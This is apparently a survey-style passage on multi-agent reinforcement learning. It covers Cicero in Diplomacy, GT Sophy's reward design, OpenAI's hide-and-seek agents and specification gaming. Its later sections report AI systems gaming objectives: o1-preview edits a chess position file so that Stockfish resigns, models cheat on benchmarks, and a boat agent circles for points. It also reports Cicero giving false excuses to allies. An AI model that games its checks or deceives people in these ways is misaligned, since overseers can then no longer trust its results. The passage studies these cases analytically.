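The guarantee fails in any game with more than two independent players, but this hurts performance more in some games than in others. Self-play produced superhuman agents for six-player poker, perhaps because poker offers few chances to cooperate. Dota 2 has ten heroes, but *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues, 2022) treats it as a two-player game because team-mates share all their information.

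### Cross-play in Hanabi and Overcooked

Cross-play, such as the games between the two DORA runs, is easiest to interpret in fully cooperative games, where partners share one score and so have no reason to betray each other.

In the card game Hanabi, players see everyone's cards except their own, and together they have to play cards in the right order. They can give only a few hints, so good partners attach extra meanings to them. For example, a hint about red could mean "play your newest card". A hint about blue would work equally well, but partners who have learned different codes will misunderstand each other. In 2020, Hengyuan Hu and colleagues proposed a remedy called Other-Play, which randomly relabels the colours during training so that a code tied to one colour stops working. Agents then have to find a code that a stranger could also arrive at.

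Cross-play reveals a problem only if a game allows several good conventions. Tiny Hanabi originally had a single best joint strategy. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (2026) changed the game's scores to create two equally good conventions, plus a safer choice for players who do not know which convention their partner uses.

In Overcooked, players cook and deliver soup in a shared kitchen. Micah Carroll and colleagues introduced it as a research test of cooperation in 2019 and argued that an agent needs a model of its human partners. The *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) cites their work as evidence that self-play does not solve the problem of working with people. Later researchers got good results with people by training agents with varied partners. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026) still found that agents generally scored lower with people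 than with other agents, and attributed the gap to differences in the participants' experience. It also counted collisions per delivery, which measures coordination more directly than the score does.

Agents from separate runs usually share code and network design, so they may agree more often than two unrelated agents would. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) examines how sensitive these training methods are to such implementation details. An agent meant to work with people must still be tested with people.

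### How Cicero kept self-play close to human play

Self-play can drift away from human conventions even when it starts from human games. Meta's researchers therefore used regularised self-play, as in Stratego, but with a policy that imitates people as the reference. Suppose people choose one action 90% of the time and another 10%, and the actions have estimated values of 0.2 and 0.5 respectively. With a penalty weight λ of 1, the agent still chooses the usual action 87% of the time. With λ = 0.1, this falls to 31%, and the higher-valued action becomes more likely.

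The researchers first used this method in Diplodocus, an agent for the form of Diplomacy in which players cannot talk. In 200 games, each with one program and six people, two versions of Diplodocus had the best average scores of all participants who played more than two games.

Cicero added conversation. Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe a process that runs again whenever the program sends or receives a message:

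1. Cicero predicts everyone's orders from the board and its conversations, weighing what people usually do against what would benefit them.
2. It chooses its own orders as a response to those predictions, with a much weaker pull towards human play.
3. For each conversation, it selects an "intent", which combines its own planned orders with orders it would like the other player to give. It considers only orders that the other player is fairly likely to give.
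4. A language model trained on messages from 40,408 human games writes possible messages that fit the intent.
5. Filters remove nonsense, messages that contradict the intent, and messages that would lower Cicero's expected score.

Self-play trained Cicero only to evaluate moves and positions, because simulating conversations would have taken too much computation. Its language model learned to write by imitating people, and the reward for winning affected its messages only through the intents and filters. Cicero also modelled only how a message might change the current turn, not how it might affect a relationship over the rest of the game. Its training never directly rewarded it for building trust or changing someone's mind.

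Cicero played 40 games in an anonymous online league in 2022. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 opponents, and it ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Nobody told the players they were facing a program, and only one mentioned a suspicion afterwards. These results show that Cicero could win against people while talking to them, but they don't show how much the talking helped.

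### Turning messages into moves

To measure communication separately, Wongkamjan and colleagues first had to identify the moves players were discussing. Annotators labelled 8,878 human utterances in a notation that records who intends to do what. About half contained no move or other game action, and only 598 gave complete details. The rest left out something that players could see on the map, such as where a unit was.

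The researchers trained a parser to translate new messages into this notation. A general-purpose parser scored 22.8 on a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the annotators. Training it on Diplomacy messages and giving it each message's sender and recipient raised the score to 66.6.

The researchers then compared three things: the orders a player planned before talking, the moves mentioned in messages, and the orders the player finally gave. Cicero's plans were available from its internal records, and people entered theirs before each negotiation. This allowed two simple definitions:

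- A broken commitment occurs when a player says they will make a move and their final orders do not include it.
- Persuasion occurs when one player suggests a move to another, who had not planned it but then makes it.

Suppose Germany plans to move to the North Sea, and England suggests Sweden. If Germany goes to Sweden, England has persuaded it. If Germany agrees to go to Sweden but attacks Norway, Germany has broken a commitment. The definition doesn't depend on Germany's reason, so an honest change of plan also counts as a broken commitment.

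### Games among copies of Cicero

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 180 games in which all seven players were Cicero. Three could communicate and the other four were silent. In a third of the games, the three used ordinary language. In another third, they could send only messages about game actions, and in the rest they sent random messages from old games.

Playing France instead of Russia added 2.8 supply centres (95% interval 2.0 to 3.6). Messages about game actions, the best form of communication, added only 0.2 compared with random messages (interval −0.5 to 0.9). Natural language was not significantly better than random messages either.

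This is good evidence that conversation made little difference among copies of Cicero, but it does not rule out a modest benefit of 0.9 centres, which would be almost a fifth of the average player's 4.9. The comparison with France reflects the advantage of a strong starting position rather than the value of good tactics. Copies of Cicero also already predict one another well from the board, so they have less to learn from talking than strangers would.

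### Games against people

Wongkamjan and colleagues then ran 24 games with two to four people in each and Cicero in the remaining seats. Cicero won 20 of them. It held 99 of the 168 seats, so it would have won about 14 games if all the players had been equally good. It also averaged more supply centres than people did with every power, from 4.1 against 3.9 as Italy to 7.9 against 1.0 as Austria.

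| Sender and recipient | Messages with a broken commitment | Persuasion attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Person to person | 1.5% | 21.1% |
| Person to Cicero | 1.2% | 8.6% |
| Cicero to person | 0.76% | 10.9% |
| Cicero to Cicero | 0.57% | 7.0% |

People and Cicero each tried to persuade in roughly 8% of their messages. When the recipient was human, people succeeded about twice as often as Cicero. Cicero was also hard to persuade, whether the sender was a person or another Cicero agent.

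The broken-commitment figures are less reliable. In a check of 4,792 messages, experts found 28 broken commitments. The detector caught 20 but also wrongly flagged 19 messages. In one error, Italy had agreed to retreat if its unit was forced out of Serbia, and the parser recorded this as a promise to move there. Short replies such as "Sure" also caused mistakes. If people write more of these than Cicero does, some of the difference between them may come from the parser. The detector also misses false promises of friendship that name no move. It did better on persuasion, where 81% of the cases it flagged were correct and it found 72% of the real ones.

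Even with a perfect parser, the persuasion figures would depend on more than the quality of Cicero's messages. The players knew that programs were taking part, and they suspected 14.4% of Cicero's messages of being lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from people. They also lied to Cicero more, marking 5.3% of their messages to it as lies and 2.0% of those to other people. (Wongkamjan and colleagues give 3.7% and 0.6%, because they divide both counts by all the messages people sent.) An equally good argument may therefore have failed more often when it came from Cicero. The definition of persuasion may also lower Cicero's figures, because Cicero tends to propose moves that it already expects the other player to make, and a suggestion does not count if the recipient had planned the move anyway.

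Wongkamjan and colleagues conclude that people could reliably recognise Cicero, but their end-of-game result is weak evidence for this. They use an F-score, which combines the share of a player's "AI" guesses that were right with the share of AIs the player found, and has a maximum of 1. It rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end. About two-thirds of each person's opponents were Cicero, so labelling every opponent an AI would have scored about 0.8. In a survey after the games, only 29% of responses agreed with the statement "I am able to identify all AIs."

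### Whether honesty was a weakness

Cicero's developers made it largely honest by basing its messages on the orders it planned to give. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Markus Zijlstra, an expert player who worked on Cicero, gives a strategic reason for honesty. Each lie makes the other player less likely to trust the liar later, so good players lie sparingly. Cicero's low rate of deception may therefore help it win, and doesn't show whether it could deceive people well if its developers allowed it. The lower persuasion rate is better evidence of a missing skill, because the developers wanted Cicero to win people over.

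Cicero was also less candid than its rate of broken commitments suggests. According to Zijlstra, it often stopped writing to a player it was about to attack, because the filters removed honest messages that would have given the plan away. After a move that an ally would dislike, it quite often apologised for not having seen the ally's message in time. It had probably picked up this excuse from human games, and people often accepted it unless Cicero used it on the same player repeatedly. The excuse was false, but it made no promise about a move, so the detector would not have counted it.

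Zijlstra also describes an apparent deception by Diplodocus, which could not talk. Playing Italy, it entered one of his home centres, then seemed to make peace by repeatedly supporting his units for no tactical purpose. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, it immediately launched a crippling attack. It is impossible to tell from one player's account whether Diplodocus planned the whole sequence. But its self-play rewarded moves that led others to lower their guard, whereas Cicero's self-play contained no conversations.

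### Does talking matter more with people?

Among people, better negotiators do seem to gain more. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label eight tactics in human games, including discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. All eight correlated with larger yearly gains in supply centres. The strongest correlation, for discussing moves, was 0.24, or about 6% of the variation in gains. Eventual winners also used these tactics more than losers did, even when both held the same number of centres.

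This does not prove that talking caused the gains, since skilled players may be better at both tactics and conversation. Still, people cannot predict one another as well as copies of Cicero can, so they have more reason to talk. Communication is probably worth more in human games than the 0.2 centres measured among copies of Cicero.

A direct comparison would have the same program play people with and without its full language. Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed a version of this, with 5 to 10 games in which Cicero could send only messages about game actions. That many games would be enough to detect a collapse in Cicero's results, but probably not a difference of less than one supply centre.

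More recent work uses general-purpose language models as players. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) includes a separate test of persuasion, in which a model plays France with four centres left and every other power allied against it. The model has one round of negotiation to improve the others' attitude towards France. Because every attempt starts from the same position, the test separates persuasion from the ability to build a strong position. Li and colleagues trained language models on 18,420 messages from turns in which human players were gaining centres. The models' mix of tactics became closer to that of human players, but the researchers did not test whether the models won more games.

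## Gran Turismo: rewarding conduct as well as winning

Cicero's training never directly rewarded it for persuading anyone. By contrast, researchers at Sony AI first listed the skills a racing driver needs, then designed rewards and practice sessions to teach them to GT Sophy, an agent for the PlayStation racing game Gran Turismo Sport. *Outracing champion Gran Turismo drivers with deep reinforcement learning* (Wurman, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) reports that four copies of Sophy lost to four of the world's best players in July 2021 and beat the same players that October.

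### The skills of a racing driver

Control means driving at the limit of the tyres' grip. Tactics are the manoeuvres for passing and defending. Etiquette means racing fairly, under imprecisely defined rules of sportsmanship. Wurman and colleagues credit Sophy with notable advances in these three skills, but say it lacked a fourth, strategy, which includes deciding when a pass is worth attempting. Gran Turismo's official *Technology* page lists only the first three and describes Sophy as having mastered them.

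Sophy learned to control the car first. Within a day or two of training, it lapped faster than 95% of the players in a reference set, and it kept improving for at least nine more days. In time trials it beat three leading drivers, by 0.2 seconds on one track and by more than 1.5 on the other two. Sophy reacted in about 25 milliseconds, while athletes take 200 to 250, but it didn't need faster reactions to set superhuman lap times on the one track where this was tested. Versions retrained with delays of up to 250 milliseconds still set superhuman times there.

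### A mixed set of opponents

In training, Sophy raced against earlier agents that the researchers had chosen by hand and against the game's slower built-in drivers, so its training was not pure self-play. Copies of Sophy would all brake at nearly the same point before a corner, but a person may brake a fraction of a second earlier. An agent used to its copies would then hit the person's car from behind and receive a penalty, whereas a chess player is never punished for an opponent's poor move.

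The choice of training opponents affected conduct as well as speed. Sony AI's *Don’t Cross That Line! How Our AI Agent Learned Sportsmanship* (2022) compares three groups of five agents. Those trained only against built-in drivers caused many collisions and had middling results. Those trained against aggressive opponents learned to keep away from other cars and were not competitive. Those trained against a mixture of built-in drivers and well-behaved agents did best in both conduct and speed.

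### The reward, term by term

Sophy's reward had several terms for good conduct, which Dota 2's shaped reward lacked. Ten times a second, the system added up the following terms, each multiplied by a weight the researchers had tuned by hand for the track.

| Term | Value before weighting |
|---|---|
| Progress | Metres gained along the centre line, or nothing while off the track |
| Leaving the track | Minus the time spent off it, times the speed squared |
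| Hitting a wall | Minus the time in contact, times the speed squared |
| Tyre slip | A penalty when the tyres slide sideways |
| Passing | Metres gained on each nearby opponent, minus metres lost |
| Any collision | −1 for touching another car, whoever is at fault |
| Rear-end collision | Minus the squared difference in velocity |
| Unsporting collision | −1 for a collision that Sophy probably caused |

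The last term applied only at the Circuit de la Sarthe, the Le Mans track, where cars exceed 300 km/h. Training there omitted the tyre-slip penalty and based the penalty for leaving the track on speed instead of speed squared.

With the progress reward alone, Sophy would learn to follow a fast opponent and collect reward without risking a crash. The passing term gave it a reason to overtake. At 180 km/h, a car covers 5 metres in a tenth of a second, so the progress term is 5. If Sophy also closes from 12 metres behind an opponent to 11.5, the passing term adds 0.5. Losing that half metre again would subtract 0.5, which prevents Sophy from building up reward by passing the same car repeatedly.

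The penalty for a collision is proportional to the square of the difference in velocity, so hitting a car at a relative speed of 50 km/h carries 25 times the penalty of hitting it at 10 km/h.

### Why blame is hard to write as a formula

At Gran Turismo events, human judges called stewards review collisions and decide who deserves a penalty. They consider the context, including what happens to the cars just afterwards. The only information Sophy gets from the game about a collision is that two cars have touched. A penalty calculated at that instant cannot account for whether the other driver will recover or spin off the track.

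The first agents that Sony AI tested against skilled players lost reward for every collision, including those that opponents caused. The agents sometimes braked unnecessarily or gave way when another car approached. To demonstrate the problem, the researchers trained an agent with very large collision penalties. It pulled over, waited for the other cars to pass, and drove alone.

They next tried to penalise only the collisions that Sophy caused. They had too few labelled examples to train a program to assign blame, so they wrote rules based on conversations with stewards. Every version had loopholes that let Sophy hit opponents without losing reward. Just over a week before the July event, Sophy was pushing cars out of the way and blocking aggressively. Testers at Polyphony Digital, the game's developer, warned that stewards would disqualify it.

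The researchers settled on a small penalty for any contact, which closed the loopholes, and larger ones for clear offences. According to Sony AI, the earlier timidity did not return because Sophy drove better in traffic and had better training opponents. When Wurman and colleagues removed parts of the collision penalties, the agents became notably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged them much too unsportsmanlike.

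### Practising starts and slipstream passes

A car closely following another meets less air resistance. On a long straight, its driver can use the extra speed to swing out and overtake, which is called a slingshot pass. The chance to do this may come a few times in a race or not at all, and only if an opponent is in the right place. If training opponents always drive on the right, the agent learns to pass only on the left. Wurman and colleagues call this the exposure problem.

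The researchers worked with a retired competitive player to choose a few situations on each track that were likely to decide races. Sophy practised varied versions of these throughout training, as well as driving alone and in traffic. For slipstream passes, simple controllers steered the opponents along chosen lines, so Sophy had to learn to pass on both sides. For crowded starts, it practised from every position on the grid. The system also saved the moment before Sophy lost control and started more practice from it, much as *CounterPlay* does.

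Sophy could still lose a skill if random sampling left out the relevant examples. To prevent this, Sony AI stored the examples for each skill separately and included a fixed share of each in every training update, as described in *How to Train Your Race Car* (2022).

Wurman and colleagues tested the effect of these choices in races between two teams of four at Sarthe. The opposing team was a slightly weaker version of Sophy, and a score of 19.5 points meant a tie.

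| Training | Average team score |
|---|---|
| Full training | 19.7 |
| Without opponents on chosen lines | 19.4 |
| Without slipstream practice | 18.6 |
| Without slipstream practice or separate storage | 16.7 |
| Without the passing reward | 14.9 |

Removing the opponents on chosen lines barely changed the score, perhaps because a single manoeuvre rarely decides a race. The researchers therefore tested slipstream passing directly and found that the special practice made the skill more robust. Even with full training, success on this test varied from one saved version to the next.

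To choose an agent for the event, the researchers ran candidates through these skill tests, then raced the best ones against each other and against people. Some candidates timidly moved aside when a human driver lunged at them from a safe distance, a tactic no AI opponent had used.

### The races of July and October 2021

Each event had three races, with 10 points for first place down to 1 for eighth, and double points at Sarthe. In July, Sophy led 40–38 after two races but lost the third heavily, and the human team won 86–70. Sony AI's *The Race to Turn a World-class AI into a World Champion* (2022) traces the defeat to three faults.

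One car spun off because Sophy used separate policies for driving alone and in traffic, and switched between them mid-turn. The traffic policy could not handle the car's speed. The researchers replaced both policies with a single, deeper network.

Sophy also drove too slowly when an opponent was well ahead. It had seldom trained with a car 30 to 75 metres in front and relied too much on an input that showed only whether any car was within 75 metres. The researchers removed that input, added practice at catching up, and wrote a test for unnecessary slowing.

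Sophy braked when Tomoaki Yamanaka overtook it on the last lap. Its training opponents had been too weak to catch up once they fell behind, so it had little experience of being passed. The researchers trained stronger opponents and added a test that recreated Yamanaka's pass.

In October, Sophy took the top two places in all three races and won 104–52. At Sarthe, one Sophy collided with a human driver soon after the start, fell to last place and still won. The researchers had given Sophy a gentler policy for the first 2,100 metres, because people made the start more chaotic than other copies of Sophy did.

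The stewards' decisions are better evidence of etiquette than the score. Across the July races, they gave Sophy two collision infractions and one warning, and the human team one infraction. At Sarthe in October, they gave Sophy two penalties for excessive contact, and the human team one penalty and two warnings. Sophy's conduct was therefore roughly comparable to that of top players, but there were too few incidents to rank the two.

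### Gaps that designers do not foresee

The October result is strong evidence that targeted training can repair known weaknesses, although the researchers changed several things at once, including the size of the network. But they discovered the weaknesses that lost the July event only when the agent raced against people, even though the team already included a specialist adviser and had written tests for individual skills.

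Sophy was still weak at strategy. It took the first chance to pass on a straight, even if this left the opponent room to pass back. It also fought to overtake drivers who were about to serve a penalty, instead of waiting for them to slow down.

Wurman and colleagues do not explain this, but part of the cause may be that training discounts later rewards. Each tenth of a second of delay multiplies a reward's value by 0.9896, so a reward ten seconds away counts for 35% of its value. Passing now and losing the place ten seconds later is therefore worth 65% of the passing reward (1 − 0.35), while waiting ten seconds for a pass that lasts is worth 35%. If discounting is part of the cause, the passing term taught Sophy to overtake but also to do it too soon.

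Reward terms can also have loopholes. *A Super-human Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Autonomous Racing in Gran Turismo* (2024) includes a wall penalty to stop the agent from using walls to change direction quickly. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) keeps a similar penalty and also penalizes cutting corners.

Language models can now write such rewards, but they still benefit from a person watching the results. In *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo*, Ma, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) had a language model write a reward for winning, obeying the rules and good sportsmanship. They trained agents on its suggestions and had it revise the reward over four rounds. When a person commented after each round, all ten runs produced an agent whose time off the track and in contact with other cars stayed within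 limits based on Sophy's. Only three of ten runs did so when the comments came from a language model. The agents raced against built-in drivers and no steward judged them, so staying within the limits is only a rough sign of good conduct.

### Sophy's later versions

The original Sophy learned one car and track at a time. According to GTPlanet's *How Sophy 2.0 is Different, and What Comes Next* (2023), Kaushik Subramanian of Sony AI said it did badly in any other car. Sony AI's *Gran Turismo Sophy™, Five Years On* (2026) reports that version 2.0, released in November 2023, could drive more than 340 cars on nine tracks.

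Version 2.1 followed in March 2025 and let players change the cars' tuning and how quickly they wear their tyres and use fuel. In GTPlanet's *Gran Turismo Sophy 2.1*, Takuma Seno of Sony AI explains that Sophy's training automatically collects more data on the parts of a race where it struggles. This reduces the need for designers to spot each weakness, but it can only respond to difficulties that arise in training. Version 3.0 came out in December 2025, alongside the return of 24-hour races. Sony AI gives no collision or penalty rates for these releases, so it is unclear whether Sophy's conduct or strategy has improved.

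### Self-play for Formula 1 strategy

In *Learning-based Multi-agent Race Strategies in Formula 1*, Fieni, Wüthrich and colleagues (2026) trained agents only in strategy. Each agent acts as a team's pit wall, the staff who direct a car's race. Every lap, it decides how much fuel and battery energy to use and whether to stop for new tyres, and a simulator then calculates the lap time. Agents start from a policy trained to race alone and learn to adjust it through self-play against a pool of the highest-rated saved versions.

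The researchers rejected a reward for winning alone because it came too rarely, made training unstable and encouraged agents to concentrate on interfering with each other. They instead rewarded the agent each lap for its lead in seconds, or penalised it for its deficit, and added a bonus for winning. One car's lead is the other's deficit, and only one can win the bonus, so the agents' interests are still completely opposed, although the researchers describe the game as non-zero-sum. The new reward gives more frequent feedback, but it does not remove the incentive to interfere, because delaying the rival by a second earns as much as gaining one. The starting policy, which had learned to minimise race time, may have done more than the new reward to keep the agents' strategies sensible.

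The best agent learned the undercut, in which a car stops before its rival and gains enough time on fresh tyres to be ahead once the rival has stopped too. In one race it stopped on lap 19 and its rival on lap 22, and it won by 12.8 seconds. It beat the three next-best agents and had an Elo rating about 1,000 points higher, but all four came from the same training process. The simulator had only two cars and one circuit, without safety cars or changes in weather, so the agents never practised responding to either.

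## Hide-and-seek: invented tools, exploited physics and tests of transfer

In 2019, researchers at OpenAI trained simulated agents to play hide-and-seek, rewarding them only for hiding from or finding each other, whereas GT Sophy's designers wrote rewards for particular skills. The agents learned to build shelters, climb ramps and ride on boxes, and they found several faults in the simulated physics. But when the researchers tested them on five new tasks, this training gave them only a slight advantage on three and none on the other two.

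### Two teams with boxes and ramps

Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues describe the game in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). One to three hiders and one to three seekers share an arena with walls, boxes and ramps. Agents can move the boxes and ramps or lock them in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. A game lasts 240 steps, and the seekers cannot move for the first 96, which gives the hiders time to prepare.

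At each later step, every hider gets 1 if all hiders are out of the seekers' sight and −1 if a seeker can see any of them, and the seekers get the opposite. Agents get no reward for touching a box or a ramp. They learned through self-play with PPO, and their strategies changed as follows.

| Games played (millions) | New strategy |
|---|---|
| 0 | Hiders run away and seekers chase them |
| 25 | Hiders build shelters from boxes and walls |
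| 100 | Seekers push a ramp against a shelter and climb in |
| 110 | Hiders move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them |
| 380 | Seekers climb a locked ramp, step onto a box and ride it to the shelter |
| 458 | Hiders lock every box before they build |

According to Quanta Magazine's *Playing Hide-and-Seek, Machines Invent New Tools*, the first four strategies did not surprise the researchers, who suspected after the fourth that the agents had finished learning. A fifth emerged after another 270 million games, so a long period without change was poor evidence that no better strategy existed.

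The scale of training also mattered. OpenAI varied the batch size, which is how much experience goes into each update of the network. With the two smallest sizes, agents never got as far as locking the ramps within the allowed number of games, so testing only at that scale would not have revealed that seekers could ride on boxes.

### Box surfing and missing ramps

Agents could ride on a box, which the researchers called box surfing, because they moved by applying a force to themselves and could do this even when they were not standing on the ground. If an agent held on to the box underneath it, the box moved too. The researchers left this in the game, and the hiders eventually found a defence.

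Packt Hub's *Open AI researchers advance multi-agent competition by training AI agents* lists three other surprises. Some hiders picked up a box and ran endlessly with it beyond the edge of the play area. Others removed the ramps from the arena. Benson, in *Scientists have created A.I. bots that can use tools and play hide-and-seek*, says they did this by pushing the ramps through the outer walls at certain angles. Seekers learned to launch themselves into the air by running at a wall with a ramp at a certain angle.

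Baker and colleagues stopped the endless running by deducting 10 points from agents that went too far outside the play area. They do not describe a remedy for the missing ramps in the main game, although a simpler version penalizes agents for taking objects out of the play area.

### Five tests of transfer

A rising reward could not show what the agents had learned, because each team's reward depended on how good the other team was. OpenAI points out that Elo ratings can show that an agent beats its earlier versions, but not whether it has gained a new ability or improved an old one.

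Baker and colleagues therefore gave the hide-and-seek agents five new tasks with the same kinds of objects and actions. They compared these agents with a group that started with untrained networks and a group trained by curiosity, in which agents were rewarded for reaching situations they had seldom visited. In the arena, the curiosity-trained agents had moved objects without obvious purpose, while the hide-and-seek agents had built shelters.

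| Test | Task | Result for agents trained on hide-and-seek |
|---|---|---|
| Object counting | Watch six boxes disappear to the left or right, then say how many went each way | Slightly worse than the curious agents |
| Lock and return | Find a box among six rooms, lock it and return to the start | Slightly better than both other groups |
| Sequential lock | Discover the order in which four boxes can be locked, while remembering where they are | Slightly better than both |
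| Blueprint | Place a box on each of one to four marked sites | Slightly better than both |
| Shelter | Build a shelter around a fixed cylinder | Same final score as untrained networks, but slower to learn |

In the counting test, the researchers froze the agent's network and trained only a small addition that read the answer from its memory. In the other four, they replaced the network's last layer with a random one and trained the agent on the new task. These four tests therefore measured how much hide-and-seek helped an agent learn a new task, not how well it would do at the first attempt.

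The shelter result is the most surprising, because building shelters was the hiders' main skill. In the game they built around themselves, often against existing walls and with seekers about to come looking, whereas in the test they had to enclose a cylinder and there were no seekers. OpenAI says the agents clearly had the skill to move objects precisely but could not use it in another setting without much more training. It says this is because the network had learned its skills in an entangled form that is hard to adapt. Baker and colleagues suspect that the three successes came from reusing what the network had learned about recognising objects and places, while the other two tests required it to reuse whole skills.

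They also tested agents saved at different stages of the game. Agents from later stages did better on the two tests that involved finding and locking boxes, which suggests that memory improved with training. Performance on the two building tests did not follow progress in the game, and counting ability appeared and disappeared across stages. The differences between the groups were small and most of the comparisons used only three training runs, so the exact order on any one test may not be reliable, but the lack of a large benefit on any test is a firmer result.

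Marc Toussaint, a computer scientist at the University of Stuttgart, asked in Quanta Magazine whether such work is meant to fit agents to one niche, as evolution does, or to give them an animal's ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The transfer tests are evidence that hide-and-seek mostly fitted agents to one niche.

### Specification gaming

Hiders that push ramps out of the arena are a common example of specification gaming, which means meeting an objective as written but not as intended. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) identify several causes in *Specification gaming* and report collecting about 60 cases.

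Designers sometimes specify the desired outcome badly. A robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the red block upside down. In other cases, a human evaluator misjudges the result. A simulated hand learning to grasp an object hovered between the object and the camera, so it looked as if it had succeeded. Other agents exploit bugs. One simulated robot hooked its legs together and slid along the ground instead of walking.

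Language models have used similar exploits in games. TIME reported in February 2025 that Palisade Research had told several models to beat the chess engine Stockfish. While losing one game, OpenAI's o1-preview reasoned that its task was to win, not necessarily to win fairly. It then edited the file that stored the positions of the pieces, and Stockfish resigned.

Some unexpected solutions are welcome. Krakovna and colleagues contrast the upside-down block with AlphaGo's move 37 in its second game against Lee Sedol, which surprised experts and proved pivotal. They place such solutions on a spectrum and say there is no objective way to separate the good ones from the bad. Box surfing is somewhere in the middle. It helps a seeker find the hiders, as the designers wanted, but through a movement they had not known was possible. A hider that runs away forever also meets its goal of staying out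 of sight, but it ruins the game.

The best-known case comes from CoastRunners, a video game in which players race boats round a course and score points by hitting targets along the way. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) explains that the researchers used the score as the reward and assumed it would reflect progress in the race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% higher than human players.

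### Shaping that leaves the best strategy unchanged

Experts typically design shaped rewards by trial and error, as Booth, Knox and colleagues describe. The agent may collect the intermediate rewards instead of doing the task.

In 1999, Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell proved that one form of shaped reward avoids this. The designer gives every state s of the game a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for states that seem closer to success. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives an extra reward of

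γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount for each step of delay.

Suppose a boat's potential is the number of buoys it has passed, and γ is 0.9. Going from the first buoy to the second earns 0.9 × 2 − 1 = 0.8. Going back earns 0.9 × 1 − 2 = −1.1, which counts as −0.99 because it comes a step later. The round trip is worth −0.19. Waiting at the first buoy for two steps is worth −0.1 − 0.09, which is also −0.19, so circling is no better than waiting. With a simple bonus of 1 for reaching the second buoy, the boat would gain 1 on every circuit.

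The same cancellation happens over a whole game. After T steps, the extra rewards add up to

γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0)

where s_0 is the first state and s_T the last. If the designer sets the potential of every final state to 0, only −Φ(s_0) remains. The agent cannot affect this, because it depends only on where the game began. All strategies gain or lose the same amount, so whichever was best before is still best. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse: any shaped reward without this form will change the best strategy in some environment. GT Sophy's passing reward, which takes back any distance the car loses, is close to this form.

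The guarantee covers only the best strategy. Training may stop long before an agent finds it, and a poorly chosen potential can slow learning. Sam Devlin and Daniel Kudenko proved in 2011 that the method preserves the Nash equilibria in games with several agents, but the method can still influence which equilibrium the agents reach.

Potential-based shaping also cannot repair a reward that was wrong to begin with. Krakovna and colleagues describe the CoastRunners targets as a shaping reward, which is fair if the real aim is to finish the race. But the targets were also the game's scoring system. If a designer kept that score as the main reward and added potential-based shaping, circling the lagoon would still be worth more than finishing, by the same margin.

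### A correct reward and the wrong goal

An agent can also learn the wrong goal from a reward that has no loophole. Lauro Langosco and colleagues demonstrated this in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) with CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still avoided the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

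In another of their games, the agent collected keys and used them to open chests, and only opening chests earned reward. It trained in levels with more chests than keys, where picking up every key was sensible. In levels with more keys than chests, it kept collecting keys it could not use. The agent had evidently learned to pursue keys for their own sake.

More varied training reduced the problem in CoinRun. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in a small share of the training levels, the agent missed it much less often.

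### Exploited rewards and skills that training never required

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) separates these problems by using two scores. The agent sees its reward, while a hidden score measures how well it does what the designers want. In one of the small grid games, the agent has to water tomatoes and earns reward for each one that looks watered. It can put a bucket over its head, which makes every tomato look watered. This raises the reward but not the hidden score, so the problem is in the reward. If both scores fall together in new conditions, the problem is in what the agent has learned.

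One way to tell whether an agent exploited its reward or was never trained in a skill is to ask how the behaviour its designers wanted would have changed its reward during training.

| Agent | Behaviour the designers wanted | Effect on its reward in training |
|---|---|---|
| CoastRunners boat | Finish the race | Lower |
| CoinRun agent | Go to the coin wherever it is | None |
| KataGo | Judge rings of stones correctly | Higher, but only in very rare games |

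The boat exploited its reward, because it would have scored fewer points by finishing the race. KataGo, by contrast, gained nothing by misjudging rings. Its training gave it too little incentive to learn to judge them correctly, just as hide-and-seek gave its agents little incentive to learn to count.

The two problems overlap when a reward leaves something out. AlphaGo, for example, gave up points when it was ahead. When this made a win safer, a designer who wanted large margins would have to blame the reward. But AlphaGo lacked a skill that its reward never required when it gave up points for no gain.

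An exploit can also keep an agent from learning a skill. A boat that circles a lagoon gets no practice at the rest of the course, so it would still have to learn to race after someone corrected its reward. In hide-and-seek, one team's exploit can limit the other team's skills, because seekers cannot practise climbing with ramps that the hiders have removed.

Çağatan and Zhao (2026) turned the grid games into text to study language models under controlled conditions in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*. On more realistic tasks, Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker of December 2026 found cheating rates from 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash across 25 scenarios, according to Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores*. The rate depends heavily on the test. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of cases on Gray Swan's tracker but in 11% on CheatBench, a Center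 for AI Safety benchmark described in IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model ‘cheats’*.

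## Language models trained by playing against themselves

The hide-and-seek agents started with random networks, so they had no earlier abilities to lose. A language model has already learned from a huge amount of text to write, translate, answer questions and do some mathematics before self-play begins. Training it to win a game may improve these abilities, leave them unchanged or damage them. The win rate doesn't measure these changes, so researchers have to test the abilities before and after training.
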